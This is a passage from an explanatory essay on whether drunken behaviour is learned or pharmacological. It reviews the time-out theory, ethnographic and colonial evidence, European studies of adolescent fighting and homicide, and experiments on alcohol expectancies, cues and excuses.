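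Alan Marlatt, who had helped to run the 1973 taste test, asked whether people rely more on drink for a time out when their society has strict rules or offers few other ways to escape them. MacAndrew said the relation wasn't consistent. Some of the most repressive societies allow almost no time out, while in some other societies people often break rules when sober and do so even more when drunk. His answer counts against the idea that drunken disorder is a safety valve for strict societies, but it also means the theory can't be used to predict where disorder will occur. *Intoxication and bad behaviour* (Room, 2001) reviewed the research that followed the book and still listed differences in how societies define time out among the topics that needed study.

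Cindy Ehlers, of the Salk Institute, objected at the conference that if any drug that makes people feel different can serve as an excuse, morphine should do so somewhere. She knew of no culture that described morphine as particularly disinhibiting, although people have built elaborate rituals around it. Valium and Librium, which resemble alcohol pharmacologically, can produce similar outbursts in people who become violent when they drink.

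Culture does seem to affect how people behave on opiates, however. The sociologist Charles Winick compared two studies of young narcotic addicts from similar backgrounds in the 1950s. Those in Chicago were alert and constantly active, while those in New York were sleepy and barely conscious. So users may learn how to behave on a drug, but the drug limits what they can plausibly learn, and morphine, for example, would be difficult to make a common excuse for fighting.

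### What Native North Americans learned from colonists

Before Europeans arrived, most peoples north of Mexico had no alcohol. Colonists often described Native drinkers as violent and out of control, and many thought that Indians were by nature unable to hold their drink. MacAndrew and Edgerton rejected this view, arguing that people with no drinking customs learned them from the frontiersmen who supplied the alcohol and were often disorderly when drunk. Colonists were not the only influence, because Native people also had their own uses for intoxication, especially where they valued dreams and visions.

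Marshall extended the argument from drunken conduct to beliefs about drunkenness. Thomas Nash, an English writer of the late sixteenth century, listed eight kinds of drunkard, including the ape drunk, the lion drunk and the swine drunk. Almost four hundred years later, villagers in Peru and in Oaxaca, Mexico, told anthropologists that a drinker's blood turns into that of a monkey, then a lion, then a pig. The Spaniards brought pigs to the Americas, and Marshall suspected that they brought this belief too, though he admitted that this was speculative.

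William Taylor's history of drinking in colonial Mexican villages, which Marshall used, gives firmer evidence. The people of central Mexico drank pulque, a fermented agave drink, long before the conquest, and Mandelbaum reports that Aztec worshippers had to get dead drunk at every major religious occasion to avoid displeasing the gods. But Taylor found signs that using drunkenness as an excuse came from Spain. Colonial courts often gave drunken offenders lighter sentences, and some defendants, prompted by their lawyers, seem to have blamed alcohol without believing it was the cause. One judge complained that Indians drank before committing crimes because they counted on "the security of not being punished". By the late colonial period, Indians in central Mexico were beginning to believe that alcohol alone could cause crime.

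Taylor also found that violence was rare when villagers drank heavily at fiestas and harvest rites, and more common in taverns. The court records call for some caution because defendants had good reason to say they were drunk. But the order of events is persuasive, since Spanish courts first rewarded drunkenness as an excuse, and people then used it and in some cases came to believe it.

It is less clear whether Native people further north could have learned the same excuse from English colonists. The sociologist Harry Levine argued at the 1981 conference that Americans before the nineteenth century thought drink made people clumsy but not violent. If he was right, Native people who traded with the colonists in 1700 could hardly have learned that drink causes violence from them. They could still have copied the colonists' behaviour. Susanna Barrows, a historian of Europe, noted that colonial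 writers described violence in taverns as normal and saw no need to explain it by drink. Norman Linton, a sociologist, complained that much of the evidence came from Massachusetts, whose ministers may have drunk differently from fur traders.

The anthropologist Joy Leland had two other doubts. The explanation doesn't account for where the Europeans got their own way of being drunk, and the behaviour continued long after the frontiersmen had gone. The second doubt has a fairly good answer: children can learn a way of drinking from adults, as the boys on Truk did, without meeting a frontiersman. The first doubt stands, although we can know how people pass on a custom without knowing how it began.

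Lemert's history of Tahiti also suggests that people can change the drinking customs that sailors and traders bring. For a time, Tahitians drank spirits in a way that looked like time out. Later, drunkenness became concentrated in a few port towns, while people in the interior drank weak home brew and were careful, partly because it was illegal and they feared the police.

### How far to trust the ethnographers

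MacAndrew and Edgerton were looking for examples of peaceful drunkenness, which anyone can find by searching enough ethnographies. A single well-described case can refute the idea that heavy drinking always leads to disorder. But to show that learning usually matters more than the drug, a researcher would have to choose societies without regard to how their members behave when drunk, as studies that code large samples of societies try to do.

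Most of the ethnographers came across drinking while studying something else. Goodwin, in *The Elephant in the Room*, quotes Heath on a conference about alcohol and anthropology where none of the anthropologists who had published on drinking had originally set out to study it. Such observers had no theory of drunkenness to defend when they took their notes. But they also had no particular reason to measure what people drank, count the fights or ask who got hurt, which are the figures needed to test the within-limits clause.

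In 1984 Room accused ethnographers of "problem deflation", meaning that they understated drinking problems. He thought many of them belonged to a "wet generation" with a favourable view of drink. Other possible reasons are that anthropologists of the time often looked for how customs kept a society in order, that some romanticised the people they lived with, and that they rarely had medical statistics to check their impressions against.

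The anthropologist Michael Agar objected that Room could speak of deflating a problem only if someone knew its true size. This objection is fair for judgements such as whether a man drinks too much, which depend on who is judging, but less convincing for injuries and deaths, which people can count. Goodwin accepts Agar's point but still recognises Room's picture of researchers who go into the field without any training in alcohol research and come to stress either the good or the bad in drinking.

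Room's charge casts more doubt on Heath's report that drinking did the Camba no harm than on his report that their parties were peaceful. Mandelbaum repeats Heath's statement that hangovers and addiction were unknown among the Camba, which is surprising in people who spent whole weekends drinking nearly pure alcohol. A visitor can easily miss an illness, particularly if nobody complains of it, but he is much less likely to miss a brawl at a party he is attending. Heath could still have overlooked violence that happened later at home.

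Room did not think that the understatement of drinking problems refuted the claim that drunken behaviour is learned. He had helped to organise the 1981 conference around that claim, and in 2001 he still called MacAndrew and Edgerton's book a landmark.

Marshall suggested combining ethnography with experiments. He said that women take the sexual initiative in some societies in Papua New Guinea, and he proposed running the balanced placebo experiment on sexual arousal there. If believing they had drunk alcohol aroused the women more than the men, local expectations would be a likely reason.

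## Do comparisons between countries support the cultural explanation?

Alcohol and violence are more closely linked in northern Europe than in southern Europe, as we would expect if people learn how to behave when drunk. But northerners are also more likely to drink until they are drunk, and they often drink in different places from southerners. Surveys have not found that northerners believe more strongly that drink causes violence. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that drunken violence depends on social circumstances, but weaker evidence that it depends on beliefs about alcohol.

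### From chosen cases to samples

MacAndrew and Edgerton's chosen cases cannot show how common peaceful drunkenness is. Suppose people get drunk in 200 societies. A researcher looking for peaceful drinkers could write the same book about 20 of them whether drunken fights were rare in only those 20 or in 180.

We can use a coded sample to tell these two worlds apart, as long as nobody picks the societies for how their people behave when drunk. Coders read the ethnographies and record, by fixed rules, whether people in each society get drunk and whether they fight when they do. In a random sample of 50 societies, we would expect about 5 peaceful ones in the first world and 45 in the second. *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World*, an essay on what predicts violence, explains that anthropologists turned to worldwide samples to avoid explanations that fit only one place.

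Coding doesn't fix flaws in the original observations, though. When an ethnographer mentions no drunken fights, the coder has to guess whether there were none or whether nobody wrote them down. Societies also copy one another. If villagers in Peru and in Oaxaca both got their beliefs about drunkenness from Spaniards, a coder who treats them as separate cases counts the same case twice.

Surveys cover a narrower range of customs, but they can collect answers from thousands of people about both their drinking and their fighting. Researchers can compare drinkers with non-drinkers inside each country before they compare countries. But the questions have to match. According to *International Gender and Alcohol Research*, earlier comparisons were hampered because some surveys counted glasses and others bottles or millilitres, and because the questions about harm differed between countries.

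### Wet and dry societies

Researchers often divide countries into "wet" societies, where drinking is part of daily life, and "dry" ones, where people treat alcohol as something special. People in wet societies have a glass or two of wine with dinner, while those in dry societies drink less often but with the aim of getting drunk. The Mediterranean countries are the usual examples of wet societies, and the Nordic countries are the usual examples of dry ones.

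Room discussed problems with this contrast in 2001, and other researchers have argued that the differences are exaggerated or disappearing. The contrast also combines how often people drink, how much they drink at once and how they regard alcohol, which can vary separately. Felson, Savolainen and colleagues (2011) report in *The Cultural Context of Adolescent Drinking and Violence in 30 European Countries* that 82 per cent of Danish 15- and 16-year-olds had drunk alcohol in the past month, more than in any Mediterranean country, and that 61 per cent had been drunk, more than anywhere else in the survey. Few Turkish adolescents had done either.

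Room and Klaus Mäkelä suggested four types of society instead. *Alcohol-related adverse consequences* (Kuendig, Plant and colleagues, 2008) lists them as abstinence, constrained ritual drinking, everyday drinking and "fiesta drunkenness". The Camba's weekend bouts would fit the last type better than either "wet" or "dry".

### Adolescent fights in 30 countries

Felson and colleagues used a 2003 school survey with up to 84,070 respondents. It asked how often pupils had drunk alcohol in the past 30 days, how often they had been drunk, and whether they had ever been in a scuffle or fight. Those who had been in one could give alcohol, drugs or something else as the reason.

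Adolescents who drink a lot may be the sort who would fight anyway. To allow for this, the researchers first measured how strongly drinking was linked to fights that pupils did not blame on alcohol. They assumed that alcohol had not caused these "sober" fights, so any link must come from the kind of person who drinks. They then measured how strongly drinking was linked to fights of all kinds, and took the difference between the two links as alcohol's own effect. They also adjusted for sex and family affluence.

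Finland is an example. The figures are odds ratios, which compare drinkers' odds of having fought with those of pupils who had not drunk in the past month.

| Times drunk alcohol in past 30 days | All fights | Sober fights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.65 | 1.29 | 0.36 |
| 3–5 | 3.06 | 1.88 | 1.18 |
| 6 or more | 4.18 | 2.14 | 2.04 |

The differences add up to a score of 3.58 for Finland, compared with only 0.16 for Greece. Greek drinkers fought more than non-drinkers, but drinking was linked almost as strongly to sober fights, so alcohol itself seems to have added very little.

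The researchers calculated a second score the same way, using how often pupils had been drunk. If southern adolescents fight less after drinking only because they stop drinking sooner, being drunk should have about the same effect everywhere.

| Region | Drunk in past month | Effect of drinking | Effect of being drunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nordic** | 42% | 2.24 | 1.57 |
| **Eastern Europe** | 31% | 1.60 | 1.46 |
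| **Central Europe** | 36% | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| **Mediterranean** | 21% | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| **Turkey** | 8% | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Being drunk had a larger effect in the Nordic countries and Eastern Europe than around the Mediterranean, so Felson and colleagues concluded that the amount people drink is only part of the explanation. But results varied within regions. Lithuania's score for drinking was 5.99, and excluding Lithuania cuts the estimated gap between Eastern Europe and the Mediterranean by about half, though the gap remains statistically significant. Slovenia, which the researchers counted as Mediterranean, scored slightly higher than the Faroe Islands.

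### How large is the regional difference?

These scores probably exaggerate the contrast, because they also depend on how often adolescents fight when alcohol is not involved. Imagine two countries in which, for every 100 frequent drinkers who have never fought, another 40 have had a fight that they blame on alcohol. In the first country, 40 non-drinkers have fought for every 100 who have not, so alcohol adds 40/40 = 1 to the score. In the second, 80 non-drinkers have fought for every 100 who have not, so it adds 40/80 = 0.5. Alcohol leads to as many fights in the second country as in the first, but adds half as much to the score because non-drinkers there fight more.

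This matters because Mediterranean adolescents fought more. Among pupils who got drunk equally often, the odds of having fought were just over half as high in the Nordic countries as in the Mediterranean ones. This difference could nearly double the Nordic scores. The Nordic score for being drunk is about 2.6 times the Mediterranean one, so the difference could explain much of the gap.

The scores also rely on pupils to say which fights alcohol caused. If Finns blame drink more readily than Greeks do, Finland will score higher even if drunk Finns and drunk Greeks behave alike.

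Felson and colleagues' second analysis avoids both problems by comparing the odds of having fought at different levels of drunkenness, regardless of what pupils blamed. Each step up the scale of how often pupils got drunk multiplied those odds by about 1.58 in the Mediterranean countries, 1.75 in the Nordic ones, 1.90 in Eastern Europe and 1.09 in Turkey. These numbers still include the effect of the kind of person who gets drunk, but the researchers found no evidence that this effect differed between regions. The link between drunkenness and fighting does seem to vary by region, but much less than the scores suggest. It was also clear in southern Europe, even if much of it comes from the kind of person who gets drunk there.

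### Homicide and alcohol sales

Scuffles among fifteen-year-olds are a mild form of violence, but Rossow (2001), in *Alcohol and homicide*, studied killings in 14 European countries from 1950 to 1995. She compared year-to-year changes in alcohol sales with changes in the homicide rate within each country. This removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as strict policing or widespread gun ownership.

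Higher alcohol sales were associated with more homicides in northern, central and southern Europe. The link was strongest in the north and weakest in the south, where it was still statistically significant. For the same years, *Alcohol and Violence in the Emergency Room* reports that each extra litre of alcohol per person was associated with a rise in homicide of 12.4 per cent in northern Europe, 8.5 per cent in central Europe and 5.5 per cent in southern Europe. *The Relationship between Alcohol and Violence*, a digest of journal papers, reports a rise of 8 per cent in Australia and 9 per cent in the United States.

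Yet Rossow found that alcohol accounted for about the same share of homicides in all three European regions. This is possible because southerners drank more. For example, if people drank 5 litres of alcohol a year in the north and each litre raised homicides by 12.4 per cent, drinking would multiply homicides by 1.79. If people drank 11 litres in the south and each litre raised homicides by 5.5 per cent, drinking would multiply them by 1.80. Alcohol would then account for about 44 per cent of homicides in both places, although each litre had a larger effect in the north.

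So the adolescent survey doesn't show that southern Europeans can drink without any effect on violence. But the homicide figures don't show who drank the extra litre, or how. People in the north may have drunk it over a few long nights, and people in the south over many lunches. If so, more people got drunk in the north, and drunk people might still behave the same way in both regions.

Rossow also found that beer sales were associated with homicide in all three regions, while wine sales were associated with it only in the south, where wine is the traditional drink. Wine itself is unlikely to make southerners violent but not northerners. Wine may be what southerners usually get drunk on, or people may behave differently after the drink they associate with drunkenness.

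The evidence on homicide is also narrower than it looks. Hockin, Rogers and Pridemore (2018), in *Population-level alcohol consumption and national homicide rates*, criticise the few earlier cross-national comparisons for using small samples of similar countries.

### Amount drunk on one occasion

The most obvious alternative to the cultural explanation is that people in some countries drink more on one occasion, and this is hard to rule out. Felson and colleagues asked adolescents whether they had been drunk and let them decide what that meant. Pupils in different regions gave similar answers about how many drinks it took to make them drunk, which is somewhat reassuring. But a boy who was giggling and a boy who couldn't stand up could both say they had been drunk. If Finnish boys more often drink until they can't stand up, the amount they drink could still explain why being drunk has a larger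 effect in Finland.

Counting drinks doesn't solve this problem. The survey also included a question about having five drinks in a row, and the answers hardly differed between regions. But Felson and colleagues suspect that southerners have their five drinks more slowly and with food, which would keep their blood alcohol lower.

Kuendig and colleagues tried to hold drinking constant by sorting young adults from eight countries into 12 groups, based on average daily consumption and how often they drank heavily, and comparing people within each group. Drinkers in the Nordic countries still reported more injuries and blackouts than those in continental Europe. For injuries, blackouts and remorse, the odds in the highest country were more than 11 times those in the lowest.

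The researchers put this down mainly to attribution, meaning that people in some cultures are readier to blame their troubles on drink. That is plausible for guilt, and perhaps for injuries with several causes, but less convincing for blackouts, because memory loss depends heavily on how much and how fast a person drinks. Half of Finnish drinkers said they had been unable to remember a night of drinking in the past year, compared with 7 per cent of Hungarians. The Finns may have been getting drunker than the people they were matched with. The top group for heavy drinking included anyone who drank heavily more than once a month, whether they had six drinks or fifteen. The threshold for a heavy session also varied, from 60 grams of alcohol in Hungary to 90 in the Czech Republic. The study did not measure violence, so we could have learned little about fights from it even if the drinkers had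 been perfectly matched.

### Who drinks, and where

Countries may also differ in who gets drunk. Where drunkenness is rare, the people who get drunk may be unusually reckless. Felson and colleagues tried to remove this difference through their comparison with sober fights, and they probably removed most of it.

Treiber and Svensson (2026), in *Self-Control, Intoxication and Violence*, measured some of these personal differences directly. They compared 704 adolescents in Peterborough, England, with 514 in Malmö, Sweden, all aged 15 or 16, using interviews from 2007 and 2010. In Peterborough, 22.9 per cent of them had hit or beaten up somebody in the past year, compared with 7.6 per cent in Malmö. The English adolescents were also more than three times as likely to have been drunk at least 11 times.

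The gap in violence was about 15 percentage points. It fell to 9 points when the researchers controlled for drunkenness and self-control. When they also controlled for moral attitudes to violence and time spent with delinquent friends in places such as shopping centres, it fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The two groups had about the same self-control, but they differed in how often they got drunk, how wrong they thought it was to hit somebody who made a rude comment, and how much time they spent with delinquent friends.

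These results are compatible with a cultural explanation, but not the kind that MacAndrew and Edgerton had in mind. The adolescents answered a question about hitting people in general, not about hitting people when drunk. A boy who thinks a rude remark deserves a punch may throw one when drunk even if his culture has no special rule about drunkenness. Treiber and Svensson also didn't know whether anybody was drunk during the violence, so they could not test how people behave when drunk.

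*A cross-national comparison of violence among young men*, which covers China and Britain, reports similar results. British men reported more violence than Chinese men, except against partners, and the gap was largest for incidents in which they said they were drunk or drugged. Differences in antisocial personality, substance misuse, willingness to confront an aggressor and similar factors accounted for the overall gap.

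Where adolescents drink may matter as much as their personality. Among those in Felson and colleagues' survey who had drunk heavily the last time they drank, 70 per cent of the Nordic adolescents had done so in somebody else's home, compared with 19 per cent of the Mediterranean ones. For pubs, clubs and restaurants, the figures were 22 and 75 per cent. The researchers think that parents are usually away when adolescents get drunk at a friend's house, while a bar has adults in charge. Those adults may stop a fight before anyone is hit.

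Being drunk was more strongly linked to fighting in countries where more adolescents got drunk. Other people's drunkenness could be part of the reason, since a drunk opponent may be quicker to hit back and drunk friends are less likely to break up the fight. The researchers could not test either explanation because the survey recorded where pupils had last drunk and whether they had ever fought, but not where the fights took place.

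They did not measure policing either. Rossow's year-by-year method controls for differences in policing that stay constant over time, but not for changes that coincide with changes in alcohol sales. The table shows how far each study deals with the rival explanations.

| Rival explanation | Felson and colleagues | Rossow | Kuendig and colleagues | Treiber and Svensson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amount drunk at once** | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
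| **Who drinks** | Mostly | Only lasting differences | Age, sex and employment | Self-control and attitudes |
| **Where they drink** | No | No | No | Partly |
| **Policing** | No | Only lasting differences | No | No |
| **General level of violence** | In the second analysis | Lasting differences | Did not measure violence | Attitudes to violence |

### Beliefs and excuses

If beliefs about alcohol explain why northern drinkers are more violent, northerners should expect drink to cause more violence. Felson and colleagues asked pupils how far heavy drinking influences violent crime. In the Nordic countries, 72 per cent said it had a strong influence, compared with 73 per cent in the Mediterranean countries. The share was lower in Eastern Europe, at 62 per cent, and highest in Turkey, at 87 per cent, where drunkenness had the smallest effect on violence. An earlier study by Room and Bullock,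 in 2002, also did not find that expectations explained the difference between northern and southern Europe.

The survey result is a problem for the simplest version of the cultural explanation, in which people become violent because they expect to. It is less of a problem for the idea of time out, because the survey measured beliefs about what alcohol does, not what it excuses. A Turkish pupil and a Finnish pupil may both think that drink makes men violent, but the Turkish pupil may also think a violent drunk is a disgrace, while the Finnish pupil may expect everybody to forgive him within days. The survey questions were also about crime in general rather than the pupil's own behaviour.

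In 2001, Room asked why some societies don't hold drinkers responsible for starting to drink, if people know that drinking leads to bad behaviour. Some societies liken drunkenness to possession by spirits, and he saw a modern version of this in Canadian court decisions that treated extreme drunkenness as possibly "akin to automatism", a state in which a person doesn't control their actions. He judged that drunkenness is an excuse in English-speaking countries, but not a very good one.

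He also suggested looking at where people pretend to be drunk, because that should show where the excuse is most useful. Pretending seems to be a tactic of the weaker side when two cultures meet, and of young people where their elders hold the advantage. This would be easier to study with a survey than with an experiment. For example, researchers could describe the same punch thrown by a sober man and by a drunk man, and ask respondents how much each is to blame.

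Room accepted that societies have changed how they behave when drunk, but thought this requires substantial social change. Kuendig and colleagues thought their own results supported him, because the Nordic countries still differed from the others even though European drinking habits had been growing more alike. But they studied each country at only one point in time, so they could not tell whether behaviour had stayed the same while drinking habits changed.

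## How could a belief or a norm turn into drunken conduct?

Adolescents in northern and southern Europe hold much the same beliefs about drink and violence, yet getting drunk is more closely linked to fighting in the north. Beliefs about alcohol are therefore not enough to predict how people behave when drunk. We also need to know how a belief could change behaviour. It might make people feel drunk, give them an excuse, bring aggressive thoughts to mind, or make them take extra care.

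### Beliefs before the first drink

People seem to form beliefs about alcohol before they have much experience of drinking it, so those beliefs may not simply record the drug's effects on them. In *The Development of Alcohol-Related Expectancies in Adolescents*, Christiansen, Goldman and Inn (1982) gave a questionnaire to 1,580 people aged 12 to 19. The answers fell into six groups of beliefs, including that alcohol relaxes the body, gives people more power over others and changes how they behave socially. Adolescents with little or no experience of drinking already held five of the six, and the beliefs closely resembled those of adults. Drinking seemed to sharpen beliefs that people already held.

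Such beliefs can form well before adolescence. According to *Do Positive Alcohol Expectancies Have a Critical Developmental Period in Pre-Adolescents?*, earlier researchers found that favourable beliefs about alcohol grow in the third and fourth grades of American schools, when few children have started drinking.

Jester, Wong and colleagues, in *Alcohol expectancies in childhood*, followed 614 children in the American Midwest, 460 of whom had an alcoholic parent. When the children were six to eight, an interviewer read out "Drinking beer or wine would", followed by an ending such as "make me feel like fighting", and the child pointed to a smiling face to agree or a frowning one to disagree. The researchers repeated the questions every three years until the children were 15 to 17.

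Children who believed more strongly that alcohol makes people sociable and relaxed got drunk for the first time at a younger age, though they did not have their first drink any sooner. They also had their first binge earlier, but that result was borderline (*p* = .05). The belief grew faster once children started drinking. *Using Alcohol Expectancies to Predict Adolescent Drinking Behavior after One Year* (Christiansen, Smith and colleagues, 1989) also found that most of its measures of belief distinguished adolescents who later became problem drinkers from those who did not.

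These studies are good evidence that people learn about drunkenness before they experience it, but weaker evidence that these beliefs affect how they later behave. A girl who has watched her father relax over a beer may have formed an accurate belief, and she may drink heavily later for other reasons. Jester and colleagues allowed for parental alcoholism, but not for everything else that a child learns or inherits at home.

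The studies also predict how much people drink rather than how they behave when drunk. In Jester and colleagues' study, the belief that alcohol makes people angry, noisy and ready to fight did not predict when children first got drunk. It might still predict which of them fought once drunk, but the analysis didn't cover that.

### Feeling drunk because one expects to

A man who thinks his tonic contains vodka will probably look for signs that it is working. He notices that his face is warm and his head a little light, which he would normally ignore, and concludes that he is getting drunk. He then behaves the way he thinks drunk people behave.

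There is fairly good evidence that people can feel drunk because they expect to. *The effect of alcohol cue exposure and acute intoxication on inhibitory control* reports that people felt more light-headed after a placebo. But when offered beer about 40 minutes after the first drink, the placebo group drank no more than the control group. The researchers suggest that the placebo's effect had faded by then, since experiments that did find more drinking after a placebo tended to leave a shorter gap. Alternatively, feeling slightly light-headed may not change behaviour much.

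Bushman and Cooper's review gives tentative support to the idea that drinkers' sensations affect their behaviour, since alcohol made no difference to aggression when something distracted drinkers from those sensations.

### Drink as an excuse

In his introduction to Room and Collins, Room gives "It was just the alcohol in her talking" as an everyday example of the excuse. He adds that American courts often treat drunkenness as a partial excuse for killing someone. People make these excuses after the act, but an excuse can affect behaviour beforehand if the drinker expects it to work.

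Suppose the dinner guest's wish to insult his host has a strength of 4, and the blame he would suffer for doing it sober deters him with a strength of 6. He keeps quiet. If his friends blame a drunk man only half as much, the deterrent falls to 3 and he speaks. Alcohol's chemical action plays no part in this calculation, so the result would be the same if the bottle contained tonic and everyone at the table thought it was vodka. The guest does not need to work this out consciously, since he may have learned that people soon forget what is said late at a party.

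The blame a drinker avoids may come from other people or from himself. Lang and colleagues' study of guilt and erotic slides, the best experiment on this route, suggests that self-blame matters. The men did not know anyone was timing how long they looked, so if they were using drink as an excuse, the excuse was for themselves. The men in Grenoble who loaded a rude stranger's food with hot sauce also thought nobody could see them. But Lansky and Wilson did not find Lang's effect on viewing time.

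If the excuse can work against both blame from others and self-blame, the explanation can become too flexible, because it can account for misbehaviour whether people are in company or alone. Lang and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring guilt in advance, which let them predict who would have a use for the excuse.

Researchers could test whether drinkers are rude partly because they rely on other people's forgiveness. They could tell all the participants that they had drunk vodka, and vary whether the person each one then dealt with knew this. Participants should be ruder to someone who knows if they rely on forgiveness, but equally rude either way if they are rude only because they feel drunk.

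### Thoughts that alcohol brings to mind

Both of these explanations require a person to think he has been drinking. Bartholow and Heinz (2006), in *Alcohol and Aggression Without Consumption*, asked whether just seeing alcohol could be enough. They started from a theory of memory in which thinking of one thing makes related things easier to think of, as "bread" does for "butter". If someone associates alcohol with fights, seeing a beer bottle might therefore give him aggressive thoughts, even if he knows he has drunk nothing.

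In their first experiment, 121 students saw a picture for three tenths of a second and then decided whether a string of letters was a real word. After pictures of alcohol, they recognised aggressive words 11 milliseconds faster than neutral ones. After pictures of weapons they were 13 milliseconds faster, and after pictures of plants they were slightly slower.

In the second experiment, 125 students rated magazine advertisements, either for alcohol or for products such as paper towels and cheese. They then read about a man called Donald, whose behaviour could seem hostile or not, such as refusing to pay his rent until someone repaints his flat. Students who had seen the alcohol advertisements rated his hostility at 7.94 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.95 among the others. The difference was largest among students who most strongly expected alcohol to make them aggressive.

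Other researchers have looked for effects on behaviour. In *Interactive Effects of Alcohol Outcome Expectancies and Alcohol Cues on Nonconsumptive Behavior*, Friedman, McCarthy and colleagues (2007) flashed either alcohol words, such as "beer", or other words, such as "water", on a screen and then staged a computer crash. People shown the alcohol words rated the experimenter more harshly. In *Effects of alcohol and weapon cues on aggressive thoughts and behaviors*, Subra, Muller and colleagues (2010) found that people exposed to alcohol cues recognised aggressive words faster and were more aggressive towards the experimenter.

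In *Are You Insulting Me?* (2014), Pedersen, Vasquez and colleagues tested physical aggression. Each student wrote an essay, saw either alcohol words or soft-drink words too briefly to read them, and then got a comment on the essay from a fictitious partner. The student then chose how long the partner should keep a hand in painfully cold water. The alcohol words made a clear difference only when the comment was ambiguous ("I don't even know where to begin"). When the partner called the essay one of the worst he had ever read, students retaliated about equally whichever words they had seen.

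In a second experiment, all 276 students got the ambiguous comment. Those who had seen alcohol words chose 31 seconds of cold water on average, compared with 21 seconds for the others. When students had to wait 7 minutes before choosing, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. After a 15-minute wait, there was no gap.

Attempts to find similar effects elsewhere have been less successful. Stepanova, Bartholow and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Exposure to Alcohol-Related Cues on Racial Prejudice*, found weak signs that alcohol advertisements increased racial bias among 118 students, but their larger second experiment did not confirm this. *The effects of race, gender, and alcohol cues on anger perception* reports that, contrary to the researchers' prediction, alcohol cues did not reliably make crowds look angrier. Hakala (2024), in the bachelor's thesis *The Effect of Alcohol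 Primes on State Aggression Among University Students*, found effects on aggressive words and hostility but none on reading faces. The thesis had only 31 participants, so it adds little evidence for or against these effects.

The most serious doubt comes from research on the Donald story itself. Srull and Wyer, who devised it in 1979, reported that people rated Donald about three points more hostile if they had first unscrambled hostile phrases. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues repeated the experiment in 29 laboratories for *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (2021) and found no effect reliably different from zero. The effect was 0.09 of a standard deviation (−0.04 to 0.22) among 2,123 people given materials close to the originals, and 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) among 2,579 people given new materials.

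McCarthy and colleagues did not test alcohol, so they have not refuted Bartholow and Heinz. But the advertisements shifted ratings by about 0.6 standard deviations, and it would be odd if a picture of beer made a man seem so much more hostile when phrases about hitting people barely do. The results on reaction times and cold water don't depend on the Donald story. They may well be real, but researchers outside this small group should repeat them with many more people.

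Even if the effect is real, it would not explain drunken behaviour well on its own. The bottles and advertisements in a bar would keep the effect from fading, but the sober barman sees them all evening too. If he associates alcohol with fighting as strongly as his customers do, he should become as quick to take offence as they are. Pedersen and colleagues present the effect as separate from alcohol's chemical action, not as a replacement for it.

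The effect could still distort balanced placebo experiments. If only the people told they are getting alcohol see a vodka bottle, researchers may mistake a reaction to the bottle for the effect of believing the drink was alcoholic. Colloff and Flowe partly avoided this problem by putting a vodka-soaked lime in every cup.

### Trying to act sober

A belief can also make people behave better. Someone who wrongly thinks he is drunk, and expects drink to make him indiscreet, may watch himself so closely that he is more careful than if he knew he was sober.

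The nearest thing to evidence for this is Abrams and Wilson's experiment on patience, in which men who thought they had drunk alcohol waited longer to see more of an erotic film. They may have been guarding against a loss of self-control, but Hall's suggestion that they were in a better mood fits equally well. In the balanced experiments on aggression, men given a placebo were also slightly less aggressive than men who knew they were sober, but the difference could be due to chance.

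People who really have been drinking seem to do something similar. When the Chippewa drinkers met Westermeyer unexpectedly, they acted more sober while they talked to him. They had a reason to make the effort and had drunk little enough for it to work.

Compensation could hide other effects of belief. Suppose half of a placebo group become more aggressive by 0.3 of a standard deviation because they think they have drunk and feel they have an excuse, while the other half become less aggressive by the same amount because they are being careful. The average effect is zero, although the belief has changed everyone's behaviour. The scores would be only about 4 per cent more spread out than in the control group, which an experiment with 20 or 30 people in each group could not detect. The small average effect of belief on aggression therefore doesn't prove that belief has little effect on each person.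 To detect such opposing effects, researchers would have to predict who will look for an excuse and who will be careful.

### Telling the explanations apart

An excuse is useful only when there is blame to avoid, whether from other people or from oneself. But a man alone at home, with nothing to be ashamed of, can still feel tipsy on tonic if he thinks it is gin, because he expects to feel that way.

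| How belief changes behaviour | Must he think he has drunk? | Must there be blame to avoid? | If nobody, himself included, accepts drink as an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He feels drunk because he expects to** | Yes | No | Little change |
| **He has an excuse** | Yes | Yes | He behaves as he does sober |
| **Alcohol brings aggressive thoughts to mind** | No | No | Little change |
| **He tries to compensate** | Yes | Usually | He tries harder |

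The last column may help explain why European adolescents with similar beliefs about alcohol behave differently, since they may differ in what they forgive. If the excuse matters most, survey questions about what people forgive should predict drunken fights better than the existing questions about what alcohol does.

### How alcohol and a script can work together

The dinner guest has drunk real wine, so the drug and what he has learned both affect him. The alcohol makes him warm and dizzy, and he recognises this as drunkenness. He has learned from other people that drunk men are blunt and that their friends forgive them. The alcohol also makes it harder for him to stop himself once he has begun to speak. If *Fluctuating Disinhibition* is right about the doses, he may lose some restraint before he starts to sway.

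Room called this altered state "an empty vessel" for culture to fill, but the evidence on restraint suggests that alcohol itself partly shapes how drunk people behave. Because it makes it harder for people to stop themselves, it fits some cultural scripts better than others. For example, it would be difficult for any society to teach people that five drinks make them more tactful and precise.

If alcohol and belief work together in this way, testing them separately may miss much of their effect. People who have drunk alcohol without knowing it feel strange but don't think of themselves as drunk. People given a placebo think they have drunk alcohol but feel little. Either group might behave almost normally, while people who have both the feeling and an explanation for it do not. In the balanced experiments on aggression, alcohol did make more difference to men who knew they had drunk it, but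 the estimates are too uncertain to rely on.

In the attention account, learning plays a smaller part because a drinker whose attention has narrowed simply reacts to whatever is most obvious. In an experiment published in *Psychological Science*, people exchanged mild electric shocks with a fictitious opponent, and a moderately distracting task made drunk people less aggressive than a placebo group. The attention account predicts this result because the task draws attention away from the provocation. The excuse account alone does not predict it, because a distracted drinker still has his excuse. But learning and narrowed attention can be combined in one account. What a drinker has learned may determine which remarks he takes as insults and which replies come to mind first, and alcohol may then stop him from considering anything else.

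### Can following a script release a hidden wish?

Even if an excuse fully explains why the guest insulted his host after the fifth drink and not at breakfast, he still had to want to insult him. In the example above, his wish had a strength of 4. If it had been zero, he would have kept quiet however little blame he expected, because an excuse is useful only to someone who wants to do what it excuses. Evidence that people use drink as an excuse is therefore also evidence that they were holding something back when sober.

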